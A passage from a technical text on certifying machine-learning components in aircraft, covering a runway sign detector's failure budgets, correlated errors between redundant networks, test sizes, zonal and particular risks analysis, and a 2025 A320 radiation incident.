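| 5 of 12 | 8 | 0.17 |
| 6 of 12 | 7 | 0.124 |
| 7 of 12 | 6 | 0.083 |

A lower threshold makes a weaker network acceptable, but fewer false detections are then enough to trigger an alert. A complete budget needs a second calculation for false detections, which could rule out the lower thresholds.

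Pai's numbers replace those in the earlier analysis. According to him, Dmitriev and colleagues chose a threshold of five detections and a miss rate of up to 0.19, which they calculated with a Poisson distribution. The Poisson distribution approximates the binomial well when there are many trials and each has a small probability of a miss, but here there are only twelve images and the miss rate is almost one in five. Pai considers the justification weak and notes that the earlier paper describes the binomial distribution as more precise. With a threshold of five and a miss rate of 0.19, the binomial formula gives a failure probability of 4.0 × 10⁻⁴, which is twice the budget.

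Pai also moved the confirmation logic from the braking controller to the learned component, because the logic and the network together determine whether the component reports a sign. The budget of 2 × 10⁻⁴ therefore applies to their combined result. The earlier analysis had classified a failure of the confirmation logic as a failure to track signs. This change and Pai's separation of a missing alert from a lost alerting function put the network's misses in the right branch of the fault tree.

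One of Pai's derived requirements needs clarification before it can be tested. It limits the share of missed images per sequence to 0.187, which is the expected share plus one standard deviation. This allows at most two misses in 12 images, but a network with independent misses at the permitted rate of 0.1 would miss three or more in 11% of sequences. If the limit applies to every sequence, a network that meets the other requirements will regularly violate it. If it applies to the average across sequences, it is looser than the permitted rate of 0.1. A developer would have to agree with the authority on which reading to use.

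### When all twelve images fail together

The binomial calculation does not account for the similarity between successive images. At top taxi speed, the aircraft moves only 1.5 metres from one image to the next, so glare that hides the sign in the first image will probably also hide it in the twelfth.

A simple calculation, which is not in Pai's paper, shows how little of this the budget can absorb. Suppose glare makes the network miss all 12 images in a fraction c of encounters with a sign, and in all other encounters the misses are independent with a rate of 0.1. The failure probability per encounter is then

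P(failure) = c + (1 − c) × 5.0 × 10⁻⁵.

To keep the failure probability within the budget of 2 × 10⁻⁴, c, the probability that glare hides the sign during an encounter, can be at most about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, or one encounter in 6,700. At that value, the average miss rate per image rises from 0.1 to 0.100135, and no realistic test would detect the difference. If glare hid the sign in one encounter in 1,000, the failure probability would be 1.05 × 10⁻³, about five times the budget, but the average miss rate would be 0.1009, which a test report would probably round to 10%.

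The whole allowance for glare comes from the margin between 0.1 and 0.124. A network whose independent misses occur at a rate of 0.124 has no allowance left. At a rate of 0.112, the midpoint of that margin, independent misses use 1.05 × 10⁻⁴ of the budget and c can be at most 9.5 × 10⁻⁵.

Changing the post-processing does not help in these encounters. Even if one detection were enough to confirm a sign, the system would still miss a sign that the network missed in all 12 images, and taking 24 images in the same glare would probably add 12 more misses. A second network on the same camera may miss the same sign. The designer has to change what the camera receives, for example with a sun shade, use a sensor that glare does not affect, or keep the system out of such conditions.

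Correlated misses can push the failure probability over budget even if no condition makes the network miss every image. Suppose the network misses 5% of images in clear weather and 40% in fog, and 2% of encounters occur in fog (invented figures). The average miss rate is 5.7%, below the required 10%. But in fog, the network misses seven or more of 12 images in 16% of encounters, even if the misses within each encounter are independent. The overall failure probability is 3.2 × 10⁻³, 16 times the budget. A network that misses 10% of images in all conditions would fail much less often, although its average miss rate is higher.

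### What the independence assumption can justify

Pai acknowledges the correlation but replies that engineers must use the binomial model only to specify the requirements, and must verify them by testing the finished component on realistic, correlated image sequences. He adds that random behaviour lies between the best case, in which the component is always right, and the worst case, in which it is consistently wrong. From this he concludes that any component shown to meet the requirements will also meet the safety objective.

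The first part of this reply is sound, because designers need a target before they have a network to test, and an idealised model is a reasonable way to find one. But the conclusion holds only if verification covers the full list of requirements, including the first, which limits failures to confirm a sign to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation. Meeting the per-image requirements does not guarantee this result. The network in the fog example satisfies the limit of 0.1 but misses the objective by a factor of 16. An applicant who measures only the per-image miss rate and puts it into the binomial formula has used the model for the purpose that Pai rules out.

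Requirements can avoid the problem by referring to the whole event. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) describes how to translate engineers' sentences into logical formulas and includes examples from an aviation case study. One requires a probability above 0.9999 that a detector finds a runway incursion before the distance becomes unsafe. Another requires a probability above 0.99 that a runway detector that is accurate now stays accurate for ten time units. Neither requirement depends on how errors at successive moments are related. A limit of 0.1% on the error rate per time unit would be equivalent to the second requirement only if errors were independent.

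Limits for separate conditions also help. Dalla Corte proposes an overall limit and a local one for models that predict a number, such as a change of course. He measures how often the prediction error exceeds a safety threshold and looks for groups of data in which this happens more often than average. He treats this frequency as an estimate of the failure probability, provided the data are representative, the labels are accurate, the conditions are stable, and exceeding the threshold amounts to a failure.

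Dalla Corte's overall limits are 10% for minor failure conditions and 5% for major ones, in each case minus a margin for unfamiliar data. He chose values that he considers ambitious but achievable, and did not derive them from a safety objective. The 10% figure matches Pai's by coincidence. The safety objective for a major condition is 100 times stricter than for a minor one, but his limit is only twice as strict. He presents the limits as constraints to combine with monitors, fallbacks and operating restrictions. To enter such a percentage in a fault tree, an engineer must still work out how errors in single predictions lead to failures per flight hour.

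### How many encounters a test needs

The most direct way to verify the budget is to run the complete component through many encounters with signs and count how often it fails to confirm one. If its true failure probability is q, it gets through N independent encounters without a failure with probability (1 − q)ᴺ. To show with 95% confidence that q is below 2 × 10⁻⁴, the test must be long enough that a component with exactly this failure probability would pass it at most 5% of the time:

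N ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0002) ≈ 15,000.

With two signs per flight, 15,000 encounters correspond to 7,500 flights, or 30,000 flight hours at four hours each.

A test that allows no failures is also hard on good components. One with a true failure probability of 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, as in Pai's calculation without correlation, would fail it more often than not. A longer test with a few permitted failures gives such a component a better chance at the same level of confidence:

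| Failures permitted | Encounters needed | Chance of passing with a true failure probability of 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15,000 | 47% |
| 1 | 23,700 | 67% |
| 2 | 31,500 | 79% |
| 3 | 38,800 | 87% |

The developer has to choose the row before the test starts. Extending the test after each failure until the result is acceptable would make the stated confidence too high.

Pai gives a different figure, 26,393 samples, which answers a different question. It is the number of images needed to estimate the error rate per image, and it comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a bound that holds for any distribution of the data:

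n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Here ε is the largest acceptable difference between the measured and the true rate, and δ is the permitted probability of exceeding it. Pai sets ε to 0.012, half the distance between 0.1 and 0.124, and δ to 0.001. He describes the result as pessimistic and suggests that other methods could reduce it. With the normal approximation, for example, about 6,800 images would be enough for a miss rate near 0.1.

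Neither number is much help in assessing how often every image in an encounter fails. At the largest tolerable fraction, such encounters raise the average miss rate by 0.000135, and the tolerance of 0.012 is almost 90 times larger. Reducing the tolerance to 0.000135 would increase Hoeffding's figure to about 200 million images. Counting failed encounters is far more efficient, because each one counts as a failure whatever its cause, and it requires no assumption about how the images within an encounter are related.

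Hoeffding's formula also requires independent samples, so the developer would strictly need one image from each of 26,393 encounters. Taking twelve images from each of 2,200 encounters would give enough images, but those from the same approach are too alike to count separately. Recording all 26,393 encounters in full would also supply more than enough sequences for the direct test.

Encounters can resemble one another too. Suppose a developer collects 15,000 approaches by filming 300 signs 50 times each. If the network always recognises some signs and always misses others, because of their surroundings or state of repair, there are only 300 independent cases. Testing 300 cases without a failure shows only that the failure probability is below 1%. A test plan should therefore state how many different signs, airports, days and weather conditions it covers, as well as the total number of runs.

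Concentrating tests on dangerous conditions can reduce the number of encounters needed. If low sun behind the sign occurs in 1% of encounters, a limit of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ on failures from glare means that the component may fail in at most 1.5% of encounters with low sun. About 200 independent low-sun encounters without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the component meets this limit. This reduction depends on the 1% being correct, and each further condition, such as fog or snow, needs its own test and its own part of the budget. The tests also do not cover dangerous conditions that nobody has identified.

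Simulation can supply encounters that are rare on real airfields. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* builds on a statistical verifier that varies the simulated conditions, samples more densely where failures are likely, and corrects for this when it calculates the overall probability. It then fits a simpler model to the results so that fewer simulations are needed. The paper also calls for flight tests to validate the simulator, because a failure rate from simulated glare applies to the aircraft only if real glare affects the camera the same way.

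The number of encounters required is inversely proportional to the budget. A budget of 10⁻⁵ per encounter requires about 300,000 encounters without a failure, and 10⁻⁷ requires about 30 million. Direct testing of a single channel is therefore realistic mainly for low-severity failure conditions. For more severe conditions, a designer will usually want to add a second channel and multiply the two channels' failure probabilities, each of which can be larger than the budget. This calculation is valid only if the channels fail independently.

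## Checking redundant models for shared errors

Suppose a system may miss at most one sign in 100,000. A single channel has to achieve that rate. Two independent channels could each miss one sign in 316, because (1/316)² is about 10⁻⁵. But if the second channel also misses 60% of the signs that the first one misses, then P(A and B) = 0.6 × P(A), and each channel can miss only about one sign in 60,000, so adding the second channel helps very little. Engineers use common mode analysis to find out which case applies.

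### The steps of the analysis

The fault tree supplies the starting points, because it has an AND gate wherever the design relies on two things not failing together. Ruan, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Requirement Analysis for Common-Mode Analysis of Aircraft System Safety*, outline the process under ARP4761A. Written out in full, it has five steps:

1. Find every AND gate in the fault tree, and every voting gate (such as "any two of three").
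2. State the independence that the gate assumes, in words that someone could prove wrong. "The networks are independent" is too vague. "No single error in the requirements, data or tools makes both networks miss the same sign" gives an assessor something to check.
3. Go through a checklist of possible shared sources and note each one that affects more than one input of the gate.
4. Remove each shared source by changing the design or the process, or justify keeping it with evidence that it cannot cause both failures or that the remaining risk is acceptable.
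5. Record the result as an independence requirement, so that a later design change doesn't bring the shared source back.

AND gates occur at several levels of a fault tree, and Ruan and colleagues warn that analysts easily overlook some in a large tree. A program can instead list the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that cause the failure condition. That list is complete, but it can be very long, and it contains only basic events. An engineer who works through pairs such as "processor X fails and processor Y fails" may never consider whether the two computers as a whole came from the same faulty specification. Checking both the AND gates and the cut sets is safer.

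Ruan and colleagues also automate part of the search. They label each component of a flight computer with its power supply, module and manufacturer, and a program flags components that share a label on two paths into the same AND gate. One of their justifications is flawed. In the text, they waive the independence requirement for two programmable chips in different modules because the chips have separate power, data links and surroundings. But their labels give both chips the same manufacturer, and their results table lists a requirement for this pair. Separate power supplies don't protect against a shared manufacturing defect, so a justification has to address every item on the checklist.

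### Adding training to the checklist

The usual checklist covers requirements, design, manufacture, installation, maintenance and the environment. For learned models, it also needs to cover the sources of what they learned. The table lists both kinds of item and applies them to the two networks of the Runway Sign Classifier, using details from *Runway Sign Classifier*.

| Possible shared source | How it could make both networks wrong | In the Runway Sign Classifier |
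|---|---|---|
| Definition of the task | The requirements leave out a kind of sign | Shared |
| Data requirements | Both datasets omit the same conditions | Shared |
| Camera and pre-processing | Glare, dirt or a colour error reaches both networks | Shared |
| Training images | Both networks learn from the same gaps and coincidences | Separate |
| Simulator | Both learn one program's way of drawing signs | FlightGear for one, X-Plane for the other |
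| Labels and labelling instructions | Both learn the same wrong rule, such as ignoring half-covered signs | Not reported |
| Pretrained weights | Both start from parameters trained on the same photographs | Not reported |
| Augmentation (artificial changes to training images) | Neither network ever sees motion blur | Not reported |
| Loss function (the measure of error that training minimises) | Both give little weight to small, distant signs | Not compared |
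| Network architecture | The same design loses the same fine detail | YOLOv2 with 19 layers; Faster R-CNN with 50 |
| Programming language and training library | The same faulty routine affects both | MATLAB; Python with PyTorch |
| Compiler and accelerator | Both networks change in the same way on the aircraft's processor | Different hardware required, but tests covered only the models |
| Developers and testers | Both make the same misreading of a requirement | Different people |
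| Test set | The same gaps hide errors in both networks | Separate sets required; one set used to compare the networks |
| Installation and maintenance | A mechanic loads outdated parameters into both | Outside the case study |

Some of these sources are easy to miss because two teams can share them without any contact. Developers usually download a large image network already trained on ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs, and adapt it rather than train one from random parameters. Versions of both backbones (the layers that extract features from the image) in the Runway Sign Classifier are available pretrained on ImageNet. Two training libraries can also rely on the same graphics chip maker's routines for their calculations. The analyst therefore has to trace each tool and file back to its origin, because those with different names can have the same origin.

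The classifier's requirements include training and testing the two networks on independent datasets, which prevents an error in one dataset from affecting both networks. But to count shared errors, the developers have to run both networks on the same images. They therefore need a third dataset that neither team has used in development, labeled under instructions separate from those for the other two.

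### What the Runway Sign Classifier's networks still share

The developers had already built a single-network version to DAL D. They added the second network so that the classifier could support cockpit warnings or automatic braking, uses they assign DAL C. YOLOv2 finds and classifies signs in one pass over the image. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that might contain an object and then classifies them. Both process images from the same forward-facing camera, and a comparator checks whether their results agree. It passes on the first network's result if both report the same class of sign and the area common to their bounding boxes is more than 32% of the total area the boxes cover. Otherwise it marks the output as invalid.

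If only one network misses a sign, the comparator detects the disagreement, and the result is a recognised loss of output instead of a dangerous undetected error. If both networks miss the sign, or both report the same wrong class in the same place, their results agree and the comparator does not detect the error. A fault tree for the undetected error therefore has an AND gate with one input for each network, but the checklist lists several ways a single cause could trigger both inputs.

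The camera is the most obvious shared source of error, since glare can hide a sign from both networks. The data requirements are a less obvious one. They apply to both datasets, so both can lack images taken at night or from more than 16 metres away. They also place the camera between 1.0 and 1.9 metres above the ground, much lower than a cockpit camera on a large airliner would be. Using separate simulators protects against the quirks of each simulator, but not against omissions in the requirements given to both teams.

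The comparison of the networks contains an error that an assessor should notice. The developers fitted a Beta distribution, which describes quantities between 0 and 1, to the measured overlaps. With their parameters α = 5.88 and β = 3.01, the mean is α/(α + β) = 0.66, as they report. The standard deviation is

√(αβ / ((α + β)² × (α + β + 1))) = 0.15,

but they report 0.54. No distribution of overlaps could have that value, because a quantity between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.66 has a standard deviation of at most √(0.66 × 0.34) = 0.47. The mistake probably did not affect the choice of threshold, which was meant to keep the system available more than 95% of the time. On the fitted curve only about 1.8% of overlaps fall below 0.32, and a threshold of 0.39 would still have met the target if the networks always agreed on the class.

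A more serious problem is that the overlap compares the networks with each other, not with the sign's true position. A high value can mean that both are right or both have made the same mistake. The paper calls the distribution normal in one place and Beta in another, and treats its shape as consistent with dissimilarity, but the shape doesn't show whether errors coincide. The paper doesn't report how often both networks were wrong on the same image. The threshold of 0.32 comes from an availability target, so nobody has shown what share of wrong outputs it stops.

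Even a small test could have been informative. The paper lists 552 tagged images. If each network were wrong on 5% of that many images and their errors were independent, they would share one or two errors on average. Ten shared errors would be strong evidence against independence. Finding none would show only that the rate of shared errors is below about 0.5%, with 95% confidence.

Confirming that two channels fail independently takes as much testing as measuring the pair's miss rate directly. If each channel misses one sign in 316, the developer would need to see about 950 misses by the first channel, with the second detecting the sign each time, to show that the pair has a miss rate of 10⁻⁵ or lower. The first channel would need about 300,000 encounters to produce that many misses, the same number needed to test the pair directly.

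### Why separate development does not make errors independent

Two networks can share errors even if the analyst has removed every common tool, file and person, because some inputs are harder than others, and an input that is hard for one network tends to be hard for the other. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee explained this mathematically for conventional programs in 1985, and their reasoning applies to networks too.

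Let θ(x) be the probability that a channel produced by a given development process is wrong on input x. The randomness lies in which team builds the channel or, for a network, which random parameters and images training starts from. Two channels developed separately are both wrong on a particular input x with probability θ(x) × θ(x). Averaging over the inputs that occur in service, written E, gives

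P(both wrong) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the product that a fault tree uses. The second term is the variance of the difficulty, which is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose the error rate is 0.001 on 90% of inputs, such as signs in clear weather, and 0.091 on the remaining 10%, such as signs in fog. The average is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.091 = 0.01, so multiplication predicts that both channels will be wrong on 10⁻⁴ of inputs. The true figure is

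0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.091² = 8.3 × 10⁻⁴,

about eight times as high. Nearly all of these shared errors occur in fog. Within each kind of weather the channels in this example are independent, so an engineer could multiply their error rates separately for clear weather and fog and then combine the results. That works only for differences in difficulty that the engineer knows about and can measure.

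Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to channels that come from different development processes, each with its own difficulty function:

P(both wrong) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if the same inputs are hard for both processes, but it can also be negative. If channel B in the example had the same error rates but a different 10% of inputs were hard for it, both channels would be wrong on only 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ of inputs, which is less than the product of their overall error rates. The designer should therefore look for a second channel that is accurate on the inputs the first often gets wrong. If the difficulty comes from fog, a second network on the same camera is a poor candidate, whatever its architecture.

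Even a weak correlation matters when errors are rare. For two channels with the same error rate p and a correlation ρ between their errors,

P(both wrong) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p).

In the fog example ρ is only 0.07, which many fields would consider negligible. With the same correlation and an error rate of 0.001 for each network, the joint error rate would be about 75 times the product of the individual rates. A report that two networks' errors are "only weakly correlated" therefore does not support an AND gate unless it also gives the rate at which both are wrong.

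These formulas describe the average pair of networks that a process would produce. Two particular frozen networks have a fixed set of shared errors, which the developer has to measure.

### Experiments with separately written programs

The idea of relying on separate development comes from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program and a voter takes the majority result. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested its central assumption, that separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor, working from the same specification without communicating. They then ran the programs on a million random test cases. Several programs failed on the same case significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and a later analysis traced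 most of these failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in geometry.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing and running programs. It combined several agents and models with three programming languages to make 69 attempts, and 48 passed the acceptance test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many programs contained the same geometrical mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle, they calculated the circle through all three points, although a smaller circle can sometimes enclose them.

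Changing the programming language or the agent helped only slightly. Among pairs in which both programs had failures, 63% of those in the same language failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of those in different languages (calculated from the reported counts). The figures were 65% for pairs from the same agent and 55% for pairs from different agents. The conventional checklist includes both changes, and the Runway Sign Classifier relies on a change of language.

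Voting was still worthwhile. A single program failed on 387 cases on average, while a majority vote of three failed on 131. The worst single program failed on 10,469 cases, but no group of three failed on more than 419. The programs in each language had exactly 419 shared failures, which suggests that the voter removed the isolated mistakes and left the shared ones. A comparator for two networks should likewise help mostly against errors that only one network makes.

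### How much neural networks' errors overlap

Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, propose a way to measure shared errors in systems that detect multiple objects per image. Coverage is 1 minus the average share of objects per image that all detectors get wrong. Certainty is 1 minus the average share that at least one detector gets wrong. For example, if two detectors process a single image with three signs, and both find the first, only one finds the second and neither finds the third, the coverage is 2/3 and the certainty is 1/3.

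A voting rule's reliability cannot exceed the coverage, because no rule can recover an answer that none of the detectors gave. The choice of rule determines only where reliability falls between certainty and coverage. Accepting a sign that either network reports reduces missed signs to those both networks miss, but lets through the false signs of both. Requiring agreement, as the Runway Sign Classifier does, has the opposite effect. Coverage matters more than certainty for a safety assessment, and the developer should calculate it separately for each operating condition.

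Different architectures trained on the same data can share many errors. In *Ten Architectures, One Error*, Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026) trained ten kinds of model, from classical statistical methods to recent neural networks, to identify crops and other ground cover in an aerial image that records 204 wavelengths for each pixel. All ten architectures misclassified the same 1,156 of 39,191 test pixels across five training runs. If their errors were independent, all ten would be expected to miss less than one pixel together in a single run, even if each model were wrong on 30% of the pixels. In one of the runs, 83% of the wrong answers on pixels that every model missed came from mistaking one particular class for another. Faghih and colleagues conclude that the measured wavelengths do not separate these two classes well enough. A sensor that measured something different might help,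 but another architecture would not.

The same experiment shows how a poor test set can hide shared errors. Researchers in this field commonly choose training and test pixels at random from one image, and Faghih and colleagues found that 48% of such test pixels lay directly beside a training pixel. When they separated the training and test areas, every model's accuracy score fell, by an average of 0.147 on a scale from 0 to 1. For airport signs, a comparable mistake would be to put one video frame of a sign in the training set and the next in the test set. Both channels would look better than they are, and the test would not reveal their shared weaknesses on new signs.

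Similar models share more errors than dissimilar ones. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) trained several types of model on 2,000 small photographs and compared their errors on 500 others. The errors of two convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, correlated strongly with each other but only weakly with those of other types of model. The researchers did not try to make the models accurate, so the weak correlations might not persist in networks accurate enough for an aircraft.

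Li and colleagues also adapted several pretrained networks to different sets of images. Networks with lower error rates on one set tended to have lower error rates on the others, which shows that the starting weights influence the performance of every network adapted from them. Because the comparison used average error rates on different tasks, it does not show that two adapted networks are wrong on the same image.

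An older experiment by Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, provides enough detail to calculate how often both networks in a pair were wrong on the same image. They trained small networks to read handwritten digits and tested them in pairs on 10,000 images. One type of network was convolutional and the other was fully connected, meaning that each unit receives the results of every unit in the layer before. The networks stored their parameters and intermediate results in one or two bits. The table gives these rates for three of the pairs, calculated from the published figures.

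| Pair | Error rates alone | Both wrong if independent | Both wrong, measured | Both give the same wrong digit | Networks disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two fully connected networks with different precision | 1.60% and 1.51% | 0.024% | 1.26% | 1.12% | 0.73% |
| Two convolutional networks with different precision | 0.42% and 0.49% | 0.002% | 0.24% | 0.21% | 0.46% |
| One fully connected and one convolutional network | 1.60% and 0.42% | 0.007% | 0.25% | 0.19% | 1.58% |

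Both networks in a pair were wrong on the same image between 37 and 117 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Pairing the fully connected network with a version that differed only in precision helped little, since the first version also got wrong 83% of the images that the second did. Pairing the better convolutional network with any second network helped more. On its own, the convolutional network gave a wrong digit on 0.42% of images. A comparator would have let through wrong digits on 0.21% of images with another convolutional network, or 0.19% with a fully connected one. That difference of two images in 10,000 could easily be chance. But the pair that included the fully connected network disagreed more than three times as often, so the comparator would have withheld many more results for no clear gain in safety.

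Doran and Reif also trained two identical networks on separate halves of the data. Combining their scores gave 99.57% correct answers, against 99.58% for one network trained on all the data. They do not report how often both networks were wrong on the same image, so the result does not show whether separate training data reduce shared errors. They also rotated the 11 images of the digit 8 that one network had misread. The network recognised each of them at some angles, which suggests that a different view of the same object can prevent a shared error. On an aircraft, that would favour a second camera in a different position, although fog could still affect both cameras.

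The pilot is also a channel in many fault trees. An analyst who multiplies the pilot's probability of missing a sign by the sign detector's has assumed that the two are independent. *LAION-C* (2025), an image recognition benchmark with unusual distortions, compares the errors of people and vision models using

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

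Agreement here means that both are right or both are wrong, and expected agreement is calculated as if their errors were independent. Zero means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means that both are wrong on exactly the same images. The values were between 0.15 and 0.45, so people and models made largely different mistakes, but the mistakes were not independent. If two channels are each wrong 1% of the time, even a value of 0.15 would make joint errors 16 times as frequent as the product of their error rates. The figure may not transfer from distorted test pictures to a pilot looking for signs, but it is a reason to examine that AND gate as well.

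### Does dissimilarity justify a lower assurance level?

The Runway Sign Classifier's developers argue that each of its two networks needs only DAL D, although the complete system has DAL C, because the networks are dissimilar and a comparator checks them. Conventional practice allows similar reductions for independent members. The developers also rely on the architecture for five of the 23 additional objectives they examined for DAL C. These include tracing the design back to the requirements and covering the program's statements with tests, which make the least sense for a neural network.

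Dropping statement coverage loses little here. A comparator can also find errors that paperwork would not reveal, such as a corrupted parameter in one network or a faulty routine in one library. It also catches the second network's errors if they have different causes from the first network's.

But the omitted objectives are meant to find unintended behaviour, and a second network can substitute for them only where it behaves differently from the first. For a rough estimate of the difference needed, suppose each DAL D network just met the limit for a minor failure condition, 10⁻³ per flight hour. (DALs are not failure rates, but both scales follow the same severity classes.) The pair would have to meet 10⁻⁵, the limit for a major condition, so the second network could share at most 1% of the first one's failures. Doran and Reif's pairs shared more than half of the more accurate network's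 errors. Their digits are very different from airport signs, but an applicant who claims 1% or less should have measurements to support it.

*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) describes further limits on such arguments. An applicant can take credit for a reduction only once. If the aircraft-level assessment has already lowered the sign function from DAL B to C because another system backs it up, the same design cannot then use two networks to reach DAL D. For a DAL A function in which a monitor supervises a learned component, current practice would require the component to have at least DAL C and the monitor to detect all the component's failure conditions correctly in all operating conditions. Fenn and colleagues doubt that learned components can meet either requirement. They discuss a higher level than the classifier's, but a comparator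 between two networks would also fail the second requirement, because it cannot detect errors that the networks share.

The reduction is therefore defensible only for the parts in which the networks differ, such as their code, libraries and processors, and only if the finished system keeps those differences. The camera, pre-processing, data requirements, labelling instructions and comparator are common to both networks and should keep DAL C, because an error in any of them can defeat both channels or the check between them. The applicant should also test both networks on a common set of difficult images and report, for each operating condition, how often both are wrong and how often the comparator would accept the result.

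If the shared errors are too frequent, adding another network that uses the same images is unlikely to solve the problem. Fenn and colleagues suggest using different sensors as well as different detection methods. For no-entry signs, the second channel could combine the aircraft's position with an airport map and use no images. It would still make errors, for example when the map is outdated or the position is wrong, but fog and glare would not cause them.

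## Checking shared locations and external events

A computer that finds closed taxiways from a map doesn't need images, but it may sit in the same rack as the neural network's processor and depend on the same fan. A fault tree shows which items need each other's outputs, but not where they are installed in the aircraft. Zonal safety analysis therefore starts with a location in the aircraft, and particular risks analysis with an external event.

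### Inspecting the aircraft zone by zone

Aircraft makers divide an aircraft into numbered zones, such as the nose compartment, the cockpit and the avionics bay. For each zone, the engineer works through these steps:

1. Write installation rules, such as "no fluid pipe above a computer" or "the cables of two channels must take separate routes".
2. List everything in the zone, including pipes, cables and brackets, and how each item could harm its neighbours. A pipe can leak, a fan can throw a blade and a computer can overheat.
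3. Check the drawings or the digital model against the rules, then inspect a real aircraft, because cables and hoses do not always run where the drawings put them.
4. Look for likely maintenance errors, such as swapping two identical connectors.
5. Trace each finding to the fault tree. If it can trigger both inputs of an AND gate, change the installation or justify it.

The original sign detector has one channel. Suppose a designer adds a second, with its own camera, network and processor. The easiest place for both cameras is behind one pane of the windscreen, but if that pane's heater fails or its wiper stops, mist or rain will obscure the view of both. Using the taxiing camera that some large airliners already carry on the tail fin would avoid this problem. But on an aircraft 60 metres long, a sign 85 metres ahead of the nose is about 145 metres from the fin, and looks little more than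 half as large as it does from the nose. The second network would need its own training images, and might be less accurate.

A shared mount can shift the calibration of both cameras without causing a fault report. If one leg of an aluminium bracket is 20°C warmer than the other, and the legs are 100 millimetres long and 50 millimetres apart, the camera tilts by about 0.05°, which moves its aim by 8 centimetres at 85 metres. A bolt loosened by vibration is a greater danger because it could let the mount turn by a whole degree, which would move the aim by 1.5 metres at the same distance. The sign might then fall outside the part of the image that pre-processing keeps, or appear to belong to the next taxiway. Both cameras turn together, so their results still agree and a comparator detects nothing. A better check tracks a fixed part of the aircraft that is visible in the image, such as the nose,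 and raises a fault if its position in the image changes.

Vibration can also blur the image while the camera itself works normally. Suppose a camera with a 60° field of view and 1,920 pixels across swings by 0.1° to either side 20 times a second (invented figures). During a 10-millisecond exposure, the image can smear over about 4 pixels, and a sign one metre wide at 85 metres covers only about 22 pixels.

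In the avionics bay, the analyst looks at cooling and power. Many processors slow down when they get hot, so the failure of a shared fan could halve the image rate of both channels. Their results would still be correct but would arrive too late for the pilot to stop. A brief dip in a shared power supply could restart both processors. Aircraft often switch from ground power to their own generators shortly before taxiing, so this could happen just before the crew needs the system. The designer can put the processors on separate fans and power supplies, and require each channel to report a reduced image rate as a fault.

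### Tracing an outside event through the aircraft

In a particular risks analysis, the engineer first defines the event and its severity, for example the size and speed of hailstones. The engineer then finds the zones the event can reach, lists the items there and works out what happens to each. Finally, the engineer combines these effects and compares the result with the hazard assessment. If the combined effect is too severe or too likely, the design needs shielding, separation or a different backup.

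The usual list of events includes fire, burst tyres, bird strikes, hail, lightning and strong radio transmissions. Hail fits the conventional procedure well because it causes physical damage. If both cameras look through one pane, a single hailstorm can put cracks across both images, and the cracks will still be there after landing.

Lightning can induce voltages in the cables of both channels and restart their processors, so engineers test equipment against the pulses defined in DO-160, the standard for environmental tests of airborne equipment. For a learned component, they also need to check how lightning affects the input images. A flash can last half a second, long enough to overexpose five of the 12 images. The network must then detect the sign in at least six of the remaining seven, and with a miss rate of 0.1 per image, it will fail to do so 15% of the time.

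Electromagnetic interference, for instance from an airport radar, can add faint stripes to a video signal, and when two video cables run side by side, it can add the same stripes to both signals. If the interference test only requires the camera to keep sending images, the camera will pass even when the stripes change the network's output. The engineer should record the video during the test and run it through the network.

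For every event on the list, the analyst needs to determine which items it disables, what data each sensor will provide during and after it, and whether that data is still within the operational design domain.

### Radiation and the 2025 A320 case

High-energy particles from space collide with the atmosphere and produce neutrons. A neutron that strikes a memory cell can flip a stored bit, which is called a single event upset. An incident in 2025 led to an unusually large fleet action over this hazard.

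On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down without a command while cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) leads the investigation. According to its account, reproduced by the independent search tool NTSB Reports (2025), the aircraft lost about 100 feet of altitude, and four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries. The crew diverted to Tampa. The French investigation authority, BEA, puts the duration at 4 to 5 seconds and says the event probably occurred during a switchover between elevator and aileron computers (ELACs) (*Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*). The A320 has two ELACs, and one can take over from the other.

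On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. In its alert to operators, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), the company said the weakness affected only one type of elevator aileron computer (ELAC) running software version L104. Airlines had to return both ELACs to the earlier version L103+ before the next flight. The change took about three hours. EASA and the FAA made it mandatory the same day, because in the worst case the elevators could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure.

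About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, according to Airbus (2025), and by 1 December fewer than 100 still needed the modification. The US rule, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), applies to 2,007 aircraft on the US register, of which about 550 might have needed work.

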